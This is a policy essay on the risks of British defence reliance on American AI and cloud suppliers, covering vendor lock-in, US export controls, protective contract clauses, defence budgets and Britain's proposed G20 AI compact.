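A supplier makes many decisions on its customers' behalf, even if it never cuts them off. *Sovereignty for sale*, an essay on the state's dependence on technology companies, says that people in Britain most often link this risk to Palantir. The company has a growing role in managing data for the health service, the police and the armed forces, and its leaders have close ties to the Trump administration. The essay adds that British governments have kept Chinese companies out of critical infrastructure but have worried much less about American ones.

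The Ministry of Defence agreed a strategic partnership with Palantir in September 2025. The company promised to invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain, and they planned to look for military work worth up to £750 million over five years. That December the ministry gave Palantir a three-year contract without a competition, worth about £240 million, roughly three times the value of their 2022 deal. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the ministry renewed because it was pleased with the software or because it had become unable to leave.

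American companies also supply much of the Ministry of Defence's computing. Google won a £400 million contract in 2025 for a secure cloud, partly to help Britain share information with the United States. The ministry's June letter on AI lists Microsoft's Office 365 among the important sources of data across defence, alongside personnel and financial records.

Updates are the most ordinary form of control. A supplier might drop a feature that only the British Army uses, because one customer does not justify the engineers' time. Or it might replace a product's model with a newer one that is better on average but worse at recognising Russian vehicles in snow. Neither decision would be hostile, and the ministry might not notice the change of model until an exercise went wrong.

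Owning data matters less than being able to move it. Palantir says its customers own and control the data in its systems. But suppose naval analysts spend five years using its software to link 40,000 ships to their owners, past routes and radio signals. They could export the list in an afternoon, but another company could need a year to rebuild the alerts, maps and search tools that depend on those links. The ministry would probably have to pay both suppliers in the meantime.

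Dependence on American companies also carries a legal risk. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, US authorities with a warrant can require an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is on a server in Britain. Storing data in Britain is therefore poor protection by itself. The Google system is safer than an ordinary cloud because it is not connected to the internet or to the company's other networks. If British staff hold the encryption keys, Google may have no readable data to hand over.

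Suppliers can also restrict how customers use their products. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry after reports that Israel was using Microsoft's cloud to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft said its terms did not allow mass surveillance of civilians. Many people approved, but the case also showed other defence ministries that an American cloud company can stop part of their work. The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic over usage limits was also about a supplier's power to restrict its customers.

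Trump's response to that dispute supports the British critics' argument. A week before the order against Anthropic's new models, he signed NSPM-11, the memorandum meant to protect American security agencies from the companies' power. The critics want similar protection for Britain, which would also need it against the American government.

The best reply is that replacing Palantir with a British company would not remove the problem of lock-in, because a British supplier could have similar control. Arondite keeps the intellectual property it develops for Cobalt, and the ministry would find it awkward to leave if no other company could maintain the software. Switching to a British supplier would give British law and British ministers final authority if something went wrong, which is a real advantage but probably not worth having much worse software.

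### Leverage in other disputes

Washington could gain influence from British dependence without cutting anything off. If a system for monitoring cables needed a new American licence every March, for example, ministers might avoid an argument about trade in February, and the public would never know why.

The clearest recent example of the United States using military support this way involved Ukraine. In March 2025, after Trump and Zelenskyy argued in the Oval Office, the Trump administration suspended arms deliveries and intelligence sharing. An American company also cut off satellite images that Ukraine received through a US government programme. The administration resumed its support about a week later, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a ceasefire.

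The British evidence is weaker. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, sees signs that Burnham's government may make concessions to Trump over Britain's tax on digital services. But Trump's leverage in that dispute is tariffs, and Washington is not known to have threatened to withhold defence software from Britain to win a trade dispute. The June ban did put Starmer in a weak position. His officials were asking for a favour when he met Trump at a G7 summit in France, which may have made it harder for him to win concessions on other issues.

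Britain has also kept disagreeing with Washington over the war in Iran and trade with Israeli settlements. Neither dispute suggests that the government is afraid to use its own judgement, though ministers may have dropped other policies before they became public.

The United States also needs British bases such as RAF Fairford, intelligence from GCHQ, and help watching the route Russian submarines take into the Atlantic. This is the best reply to the argument about leverage, because an American official who threatened Britain's software would risk losing all of that. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* advises leaders to keep this kind of leverage within alliances and use it as a deterrent, not as a routine weapon. Ukraine's experience shows how fast American support can stop, but it is a poor guide to how Washington would treat Britain, because Ukraine had much less to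 offer in return and was fighting for its survival.

### The American lead and the price of an alternative

Supporters of close cooperation point out that the best models are American. Fortune noted in June that Europe has no frontier AI company apart from France's Mistral, whose models lag behind. Europe also has expensive energy and less capital for data centres. If British forces refused American models, they would have to use weaker ones, which would put them at a disadvantage against adversaries such as Russia.

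The Ministry of Defence's leaders accepted this in the letter they published on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. They sought Washington's help to get American frontier models, and aimed to make frontier models available "as soon as possible across all classifications", meaning on secret networks as well as ordinary ones.

They also wanted to avoid lock-in by buying software in parts that fit together, so that the ministry could use several suppliers. Arondite's contract is an early attempt at this. The approach would protect the ministry well if one company raised its prices or went bankrupt, but much less if the United States banned exports and all the interchangeable models were American.

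Putting frontier models on secret networks could make Britain less vulnerable to a sudden American export ban. Secret networks cannot send queries to an ordinary American data centre, so the supplier would have to install a copy of the model on isolated British servers. That copy would keep running if Washington stopped further exports. But the American government would first have to allow the copy to leave, and AI companies guard their models closely because a thief could copy years of work in a few hours.

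Some supporters see competition with China as another reason to work with the United States. The Council on Geostrategy's *Burden sharing* reports that China makes more than a third of the world's vehicles and over half of its commercial ships, and argues that Britain and the United States should rebuild their industrial and technological strength together. Britain is too small to compete with China alone. That is equally an argument for working with Japan or Germany, though neither has AI companies to match the American ones.

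A complete national alternative would be extremely expensive. Amazon planned to invest well over $100 billion in 2026, much of it in data centres. At that rate, it would spend £1.1 billion in less than a week. The Tony Blair Institute warns governments against treating too many technologies as security matters and against investing where they cannot achieve real resilience. Readers may want to discount its advice a little because it has received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, who co-founded the American cloud company Oracle, but the spending figures support it.

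However, protecting cables and bases may need less American AI than the wider debate implies. Recognising submarines by sound takes a specialised program, and the Royal Navy has its own recordings of Russian vessels, which American AI companies are unlikely to have. A small British team could train such a program for a few million pounds. The ministry could then keep American frontier models for summarising reports and writing software, where a three-week interruption would be annoying but not dangerous.

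### The £1.1 billion sovereignty plan and its critics

Burnham's government has taken a middle course with a £1.1 billion AI sovereignty plan. It includes £750 million for a national AI supercomputer and British chip-making, according to SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*. The plan followed a warning from the House of Commons science committee that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for access to critical technologies.

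The supercomputer would let British researchers train and run models in Britain. It will probably still contain American-designed processors, because Nvidia dominates the market. But owning a processor is much safer than renting a model, because even if Washington stopped the next delivery, it could not easily switch off machines already running in Britain.

Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting, a British consultancy, told SC Media UK that companies could gain a good deal of control through domestic hosting, smaller specialist models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But he said that if the most capable models stayed under foreign control, companies would have "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty". Open-weight models are a particularly good defence against a ban, because nobody can recall a file already on a British server. However, many of the best open-weight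 models come from Chinese companies, which is a problem for the armed forces.

The government also has a £500 million fund for British AI companies, to which it added £60 million in October. CSIS reports that in March the government directed all departments to prioritise British AI suppliers because AI is important to national security. Some of this money may overlap with the £1.1 billion plan, so adding the figures could exaggerate the total. It is also unclear how much will reach the armed forces.

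The trade body UKAI, which represents more than 270 British AI businesses, thinks the government's approach is too fragmented. In late October it called for a single action plan in the coming Budget and warned that Britain risked becoming a "vassal state" (Woollacott, 2026, *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*). Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point wanted a detailed strategy for AI tools to support critical national infrastructure, with a place in the defence budget.

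UKAI's complaint about fragmentation is reasonable. The money comes from several schemes with different purposes, and none is obviously responsible for keeping a port or a power station running if an American model becomes unavailable. The phrase "vassal state" is an exaggeration, since a vassal could not have defied Washington over the settlements. The warning was about British AI policy in general, not the partnership with the Department of War, and UKAI's members would expect to win some of the contracts.

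Phil Tinline was more hopeful in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch* (2026), an article for the London think tank Chatham House. Tinline argues that the United States offers the most advanced defence technology but that relying on it reduces sovereignty, and that Britain can still develop AI and other high technology without giving up either its autonomy or the alliance. The article came out in September with an illustration dated the 9th, so Tinline probably wrote it before Burnham announced the partnership on the 22nd, and it should not count as a verdict on the partnership.

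Tinline's position is attractive, and the partnership could be compatible with it. Britain would need to decide which parts of a system it must control, such as its sensor data, its testing and a simple backup model, and which it can safely rent. It also has other partners. Cole and Wilkinson note that Ukraine has made Britain the first foreign country with access to its Avengers AI Labs, where British forces can train their AI on battlefield data. That data would still be useful if an American supplier withdrew. The difficult cases are systems where the rented part provides most of the capability, because the backup would then be much worse, and officials would be tempted to stop paying for it after a few years without needing it.

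### Contract terms that would reduce the risk

The ministry's policy on AI, JSP 936, already directs project teams to consider foreign export controls so that Britain keeps the "Freedom of Action" to maintain, change and operate a system. But the ministry's standard contract conditions date from an era of patents and technical drawings, and CSIS finds that none of them properly covers a model's training data or its weights, the numbers set during training that the model needs to run.

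Cooke recommends clauses for AI contracts above a certain size. The table's right-hand column is an inference about how much each clause would have helped a British customer in June 2026.

| Contract term | Purpose | Help against the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice before a supplier withdraws or changes a service | Gives the ministry time to prepare | None, because Anthropic had to obey its government |
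| A copy of the model and training data with a neutral third party (escrow) | Keeps the system running if the supplier fails or refuses access | Good, if the copy was already in Britain and usable without a new licence |
| Step-in rights and a named successor | Lets the ministry or another company take over | Little, without a copy of the model |
| Tools and documents for moving to another supplier | Reduces lock-in | Good, while other suppliers remained available |
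| Disclosure of the models, components and countries a product relies on | Reveals hidden dependence | An early warning |

Disclosure is probably the cheapest of these and the easiest to get. A British company with British staff might sell the ministry a planning tool that has a British name but sends every question to an American model. Without disclosure, officials could count the tool as a sovereign product and discover its reliance on the American model only when the tool stopped working.

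Escrow would give the best protection, but American AI companies would be the least likely to agree to it. Their model weights are their most valuable secret, and a ministry with £25 million a year for its AI taskforce is too small a customer to insist on it. The ministry has a better chance with smaller companies that make specialised programs, which it would also need most during an attack on cables.

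For frontier models, the ministry may have to settle for being able to switch to a backup. It could test this by turning off the American model for a day during an exercise and seeing whether the backup and its users could cope. If a headquarters that normally checks 100 alerts a day managed only 30, commanders would know before a real interruption how many extra staff they needed.

No contract with a company can stop the US government from using its export laws. Only an agreement between the two governments could deal with that, and the partnership is a sensible place to negotiate one. The United States could grant a standing licence for named models in British defence systems, and promise several months' notice before withdrawing it, except in an emergency. The Commerce Department issued the June order, so British negotiators would need its agreement as well as CDAO's.

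## How the partnership fits British defence, AI and foreign policy

The partnership suits British defence policy, because ministers had decided to buy more AI, uncrewed vehicles and seabed surveillance long before Burnham went to New York. It is harder to combine with his plans for technology and diplomacy. His government is in a dispute with Washington over a tax on American technology companies, and he wants the G20 to agree common AI principles, while Trump opposes any global scheme to control AI.

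### The defence review and the investment plan

The government published the Strategic Defence Review on 2 June 2025. Starmer had asked three outsiders to lead it: George Robertson, a former NATO secretary general; Richard Barrons, a retired general; and Fiona Hill, who advised Trump on Russia in his first term. The government accepted all 62 of their recommendations.

The 2025 Strategic Defence Review made AI and autonomy an immediate priority for the armed forces. It recommended that the Ministry of Defence spend at least 10% of its equipment budget on novel technology each year and build a "digital targeting web" by 2027, for which the government promised £1 billion. The web is meant to link sensors, commanders and weapons across the services, so that a drone that spots a missile launcher can send the launcher's position directly to a ship within range. The same links would help protect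 undersea cables, because patrol aircraft crews, frigate captains and operators on shore all need to see the same suspicious ship.

The 2025 Strategic Defence Review recommended that the Royal Navy take a leading role in protecting undersea cables and pipelines. When Burnham promised the UN that Britain would use AI to protect its infrastructure, that aim was at least 15 months old, but the partnership with the United States was new.

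The UK government had meant to publish the Defence Investment Plan, which sets out the funding, in autumn 2025, but published it on 30 June 2026. Neither government has connected the partnership to any of these budgets, so the right-hand column of the table is inferred.

| Aim in the review | Money in the investment plan | What the partnership could add (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Faster use of AI | £100 million for TF RAID | American models and software |
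| More autonomy | Over £5 billion for uncrewed systems | Joint trials and shared control software |
| Protection of cables and pipelines | £330 million, plus £20 million for AI to handle underwater data | Help with detection |
| Air and missile defence | £790 million for the UK and its overseas bases | Software that recognises drones |

The funding for cables, underwater data and air defence is £1.14 billion, or about 0.4% of the plan's £298 billion. The true share is higher because some of the uncrewed systems will also watch the sea. It is still small for an aim that the Prime Minister announced at the UN. American software could help Britain get more from this money. For example, if CDAO already had a program that sorted sonar recordings, Britain could spend its £20 million on adapting it to British waters instead of writing a new one.

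The review's advice on the United States is harder to follow. It described the country as Britain's closest defence ally and supported AUKUS, but warned that American priorities were moving towards the Indo-Pacific and the defence of American territory. It recommended a "NATO first" policy, in which Britain would plan and equip its forces mainly to fight alongside its European and North American allies.

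A partnership between one British office and one American office follows the first part of that advice, but whether it follows the second depends on who else can use the results. If Norwegian and Dutch crews could run the same detection software, the partnership would strengthen NATO's monitoring of the North Sea. If American rules restricted the software to Britain and the United States, British frigates might be better connected to the US Navy than to the Norwegian ships beside them.

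In his UN speech, Burnham promised to meet Britain's NATO commitments and strengthen European capabilities. NATO's June 2025 target is for members to spend 3.5% of GDP on core defence by 2035 and another 1.5% on related security, which can include protecting infrastructure. Joint work on cables could count towards that target regardless of who wrote the software.

### The Tech Prosperity Deal

Britain had already tried to tie its AI plans to those of the United States. The two governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal in September 2025, during Trump's state visit. It was an informal memorandum of understanding that covered nuclear energy, quantum technology, joint AI research, exports of data centres and AI models, and shared AI standards, according to Kirkwood. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave announced £31 billion of investment alongside it, mostly in data centres and similar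 infrastructure.

The United States suspended the deal within three months. As Kirkwood explains, it did so because of disputes over American farm products, online safety rules and digital taxes, none of which had much to do with quantum computers or AI research. The memorandum made suspension easy because it was to take effect only alongside progress on a wider trade deal. Companies have since abandoned some of the promised investment. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that talks had restarted, but by late October the two sides had still not resolved the tax or online safety disputes.

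The Digital Services Tax takes 2% of the revenue that search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to companies with revenue of more than £500 million from these services worldwide and more than £25 million from British users. Most of the companies big enough to pay are American, so Trump's officials call the tax discriminatory, and they have threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes. British ministers reply that companies should pay tax on their profits where they create value.

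In August Burnham's government said it was willing to "discuss" the tax, but Politico reported that ministers wanted to replace it with a global solution once one existed, not scrap it. Campaigners still fear that Burnham will trade it away. The tax raises around £800 million a year, eight times TF RAID's four-year funding.

The dispute over the Online Safety Act may be harder to settle. It makes websites and apps responsible for dealing with illegal material and protecting children, and the regulator Ofcom can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. The Trump administration sees such laws as censorship of American companies. Ministers can replace the revenue from a tax, but they would struggle to justify to parents weakening child protection in return for better ship-tracking software.

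Washington is not known to have linked the defence partnership to either dispute. Such a link would be less natural than it was for the Tech Prosperity Deal, because trade officials do not run CDAO and American forces benefit when British systems work with theirs. But the United States suspended that deal even though it had a signed text, a ceremony and billions of pounds in company pledges, and the partnership has no known text. A memorandum with no reference to trade would be a useful protection, even without legal force.

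A revived deal could help the partnership by getting British and American civilian bodies to agree on how to test an AI model. TF RAID could then accept some American results instead of repeating every test. Those results would be more useful for general-purpose models than for specialised military programs.

### Burnham's changes to the departments

Burnham has also changed who is responsible for technology. Under Starmer, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology handled AI, data centres and online safety. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, now works across the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and attends cabinet. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said he was working closely with another cabinet minister, Lisa Nandy, on new social harms.

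Burnham has said he needed persuading to put an AI minister in the cabinet. In the week of 30 November, he told an audience that the weight AI had gained in his four months in office was unthinkable. Some of his more technically minded colleagues mocked the remark on WhatsApp, according to a Greek summary of a Politico article, Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). Before taking office, Burnham had suggested he would drop Starmer's "tech boosterism" and support tougher regulation, but Kirkwood finds his approach in government scattered.

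The new structure makes some sense for the partnership, because the Cabinet Office coordinates departments and protecting infrastructure involves most of them. But one department now has to promote trade with American technology companies and back British ones, and the Ministry of Defence still runs TF RAID separately. If Washington offered a better deal on AI exports in return for a lower digital tax, the business department might welcome it, the Treasury would lose revenue, and the Ministry of Defence would mainly be concerned with whether its software would keep working.

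On 30 November, the day he told MPs about the cyber attack on the benefits department, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair and that could settle such arguments. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes the committee's job as unlocking the opportunities of AI while managing it safely, and does not mention military AI. The release also reports civilian spending of £500 million in the latest Budget for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. That is far more than TF RAID's budget, and a reasonable choice if attacks on computer networks are growing as fast as Burnham told MPs. He said organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined.

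### The G20 plan and Trump's rejection

At a summit in Miami in December 2026, Britain takes over from the United States as president of the G20, a forum of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. On the eve of the General Assembly, Burnham told reporters he would use the presidency to seek a worldwide agreement on AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called Britain "uniquely positioned" to lead and said it could be an "honest broker". He cited its relations with the EU, the United States and China and the expertise of the AI Security Institute. According to ABC News, he described the relationship with China as "a strong dialogue", a weaker claim than the good relations he said Britain had with the EU and the United States.

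Trump spoke to the General Assembly first. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and compared people who warn about the technology to those who warn about climate change (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). He also said he would not stifle something that would be bigger than the industrial revolution, and that his Department of Justice would watch AI closely, according to China's state news agency (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026).

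Hours later Burnham announced the defence partnership and the G20 plan in the same speech. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reports that he promised to work towards "a common set of global principles and standards" (translated back into English from Danish) that would give governments the transparency and access they needed. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also said elected governments must take the fundamental decisions about AI.

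The two leaders' positions are far apart but not quite opposites. Trump objected to a scheme to control AI, while Burnham proposed principles, which countries can adopt without giving anyone power over them. American officials had been more specific three weeks earlier, when they asked other G20 members before a meeting in North Carolina not to create new institutions for governing AI, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and safety. Stan points out that the G20 cannot force any country to act, but national governments cite its agreed language when they write their own rules. American negotiators therefore have a reason to resist even weak wording.

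Burnham's plan became more definite on 30 November. He now wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles, which the Prime Minister's Office calls guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

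The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit. So far the compact is only a British proposal, as EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) notes.

The principle of independent checks will probably be the hardest for Washington to accept. An American company can report an incident to its own government without any new institution, but independent checks require somebody to choose the experts and decide what they may see. Burnham suggested to MPs that the experts could work inside the AI companies. He also took care to call "guardrails" "President Trump's phrase", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. This was sensible, since Trump will find it easier to accept an idea he can present as his own.

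Britain has put the compact ahead of its own AI law. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces dedicated legislation, although some in Parliament are pressing for stronger domestic oversight. If the G20 talks fail in late 2027, Britain will have spent a year with neither an agreement nor a law. In the meantime, it will also be less persuasive to other countries, because it will be asking developers to accept outside checks that it does not yet require at home.

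### Does the defence tie help Britain to broker?

Public debate about the G20 plan has mostly concerned obstacles other than the defence partnership. The Politico article that Enikos summarises lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, splits within the British government and warnings from technology companies. The partnership's effect on Burnham's chances therefore has to be inferred.

The partnership could help Britain pursue an international AI agreement that includes the United States. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so an agreement without the United States would leave out the models that worry people most. Trump distrusts foreigners who want to regulate American technology, but a prime minister who is also building military AI with the Department of War is harder to dismiss as someone who wants to hold it back. Joint work would also give British officials regular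 contact with Americans who know how AI fails in practice. If officials from both countries had seen the same program mistake fishing boats for submarines, they might find it easier to agree on what an incident report should contain.

Britain also has a precedent in the AI safety summit that Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both signed a declaration there on the risks of the most advanced AI, and China did so even though Britain was already in AUKUS and the Five Eyes. But the declaration committed its signatories to very little, and China might be less willing to sign a text that let foreign experts examine its companies' models.

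That is where the defence tie could do most harm. Burnham is offering other countries the help of the AI Security Institute, which is drafting the G20 standards and could test their models. The Ministry of Defence also lists the institute among TF RAID's partner bodies. Suppose a Chinese company let the institute examine a new model, and the testers found that a certain kind of prompt made the model ignore instructions. Chinese officials would have good reason to ask whether TF RAID would learn of the weakness and tell CDAO. Britain could promise to keep the information separate, but Beijing could not check whether it kept that promise.

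A less drastic solution than splitting up the institute would be for each country to test its own models using a shared method. Results would be harder to compare, since a government might test its national champion less strictly, but no country would have to open its models to another's military ally.

The partnership is also hard to reconcile with Burnham's principle that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, because CDAO works under a strategy that treats moving too slowly as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment. Burnham could avoid the conflict by limiting the compact to civilian AI, just as the European Union excluded military systems from its AI Act. Many countries would find that unsatisfactory. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the same assembly that killer robots must have no place in the future, according to Borenstein, and a compact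 on human control that left out weapons would not address his concern.

Other governments may doubt that Britain is independent enough. President Emmanuel Macron of France told the assembly that nobody wanted to be a vassal of the great powers. He proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build an advanced open-source model, according to the Korean report *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (정, 2026). Burnham chose to build military AI with one of those powers. A country that preferred Macron's approach might still support the compact, but it would be less likely to see Britain, the compact's sponsor, as neutral.

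The partnership probably changes Britain's position only a little. China has treated Britain as an American ally for decades and learns nothing new from a partnership with no known projects. The harm would grow if the AI Security Institute began testing shared military systems under the partnership. The benefit also seems limited, because Trump rejected global control on the day of the announcement and there is no sign that military cooperation has softened his view. The United States and China also do not always need a go-between. President Xi Jinping visited Washington that same week, and he and Trump disagreed about AI, among other subjects.

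### The agreement with Germany

Sixteen days after the UN speech, Burnham went to Berlin and agreed a partnership with Chancellor Friedrich Merz against hybrid threats, which stop short of open war. It covers much of what people might expect the American partnership to cover. The Prime Minister's Office's *UK and Germany launch joint-partnership to counter sabotage and cyber attacks* (2026) names cyber attacks, sabotage and threats to critical infrastructure, and singles out Russia. Burnham also expressed solidarity with Merz over a recent attempted Russian drone attack at Leipzig airport.

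The UK–Germany partnership has a text that both governments agreed, which is one paragraph of the Prime Minister's Office's *Joint UK-Germany Statement* (2026). It is more cautious than the British press release from that morning. The release promised that the two countries would "disrupt" hostile activity and "degrade" attackers' ability to operate in Europe. In the joint statement, they undertook to protect infrastructure better and improve their ability to "monitor, mitigate and counter" threats, and did not mention Russia. Only a British description of the American partnership exists, and an agreed text with Washington might also promise less.

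The two leaders also completed the ratification of the Kensington Treaty, a 2025 agreement on cooperation in areas including defence and security. The hybrid partnership builds on this treaty, so it has a firmer legal basis than the American one. However, CircleID's *UK and Germany Agree to Coordinate Cyber Defense Against Infrastructure Sabotage* found that the British announcement did not name the agencies, the sectors or the way the countries would exchange intelligence. The leaders also announced no money for the partnership. They raised joint funding for quantum research to €19.5 million, so they were willing to give a figure when they had a definite programme.

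The German partnership is mainly about people working together. *PM meeting with Chancellor Merz of Germany* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists information sharing, contingency planning and crisis response. The partnership could complement the American one, which is mainly about technology. For example, German officials could warn that a ship had left port with damaged anchor gear, and software from the American partnership could watch for it. A separate "Industrial Tech Corridor" is meant to connect AI companies in Britain and Germany with industrial customers, which might in time give the Ministry of Defence more suppliers outside the United States.

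### The National Centre for Information Defence

Burnham's other security announcement at the UN, a planned centre to counter hostile states' disinformation, needs no foreign partner. The National Centre for Information Defence is also meant to identify deepfakes that damage British interests. Burnham told MPs on 12 October that the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee had recommended the centre.

Burnham's evidence in the UN speech was mostly about Russia. He said the Kremlin spends about £1.3 billion a year on manipulating information, and that its agencies had forged the branding of 28 British organisations, including the BBC. He offered to share British experience with other countries and cited Britain's help in protecting Moldova's elections. He did not give a budget or opening date for the centre.

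| | UK–US partnership | UK–German partnership | National Centre for Information Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | TF RAID and CDAO | The two governments; no agencies named | Britain's security chiefs are setting it up |
| Against what | Threats to infrastructure, "from sea lanes to air space" | Cyber attacks, sabotage and other hybrid threats | Hostile states' disinformation and deepfakes |
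| Main activity | Delivering AI and autonomy | Sharing information and planning for crises | Detecting, attributing and disrupting campaigns |
| Agreed text | None known | One paragraph in a joint statement | None needed with another country |
| Money and deadline | None announced | None announced | None announced |

A single attack could involve all three. Suppose a cargo ship breaks a power cable in the North Sea, and within an hour hundreds of fake accounts claim that the British government cut it to raise energy prices. Software from the American partnership might identify the ship. British and German officials would compare what they knew and coordinate repairs, while the new centre traced the accounts. The government would want to rebut the story quickly by publishing the ship's track. If the track came partly from American satellites or classified American software, the government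 would first need US permission, and after a day's delay, most people might have heard only the false version. The partnership's officials could agree in advance which kinds of evidence either country may release.
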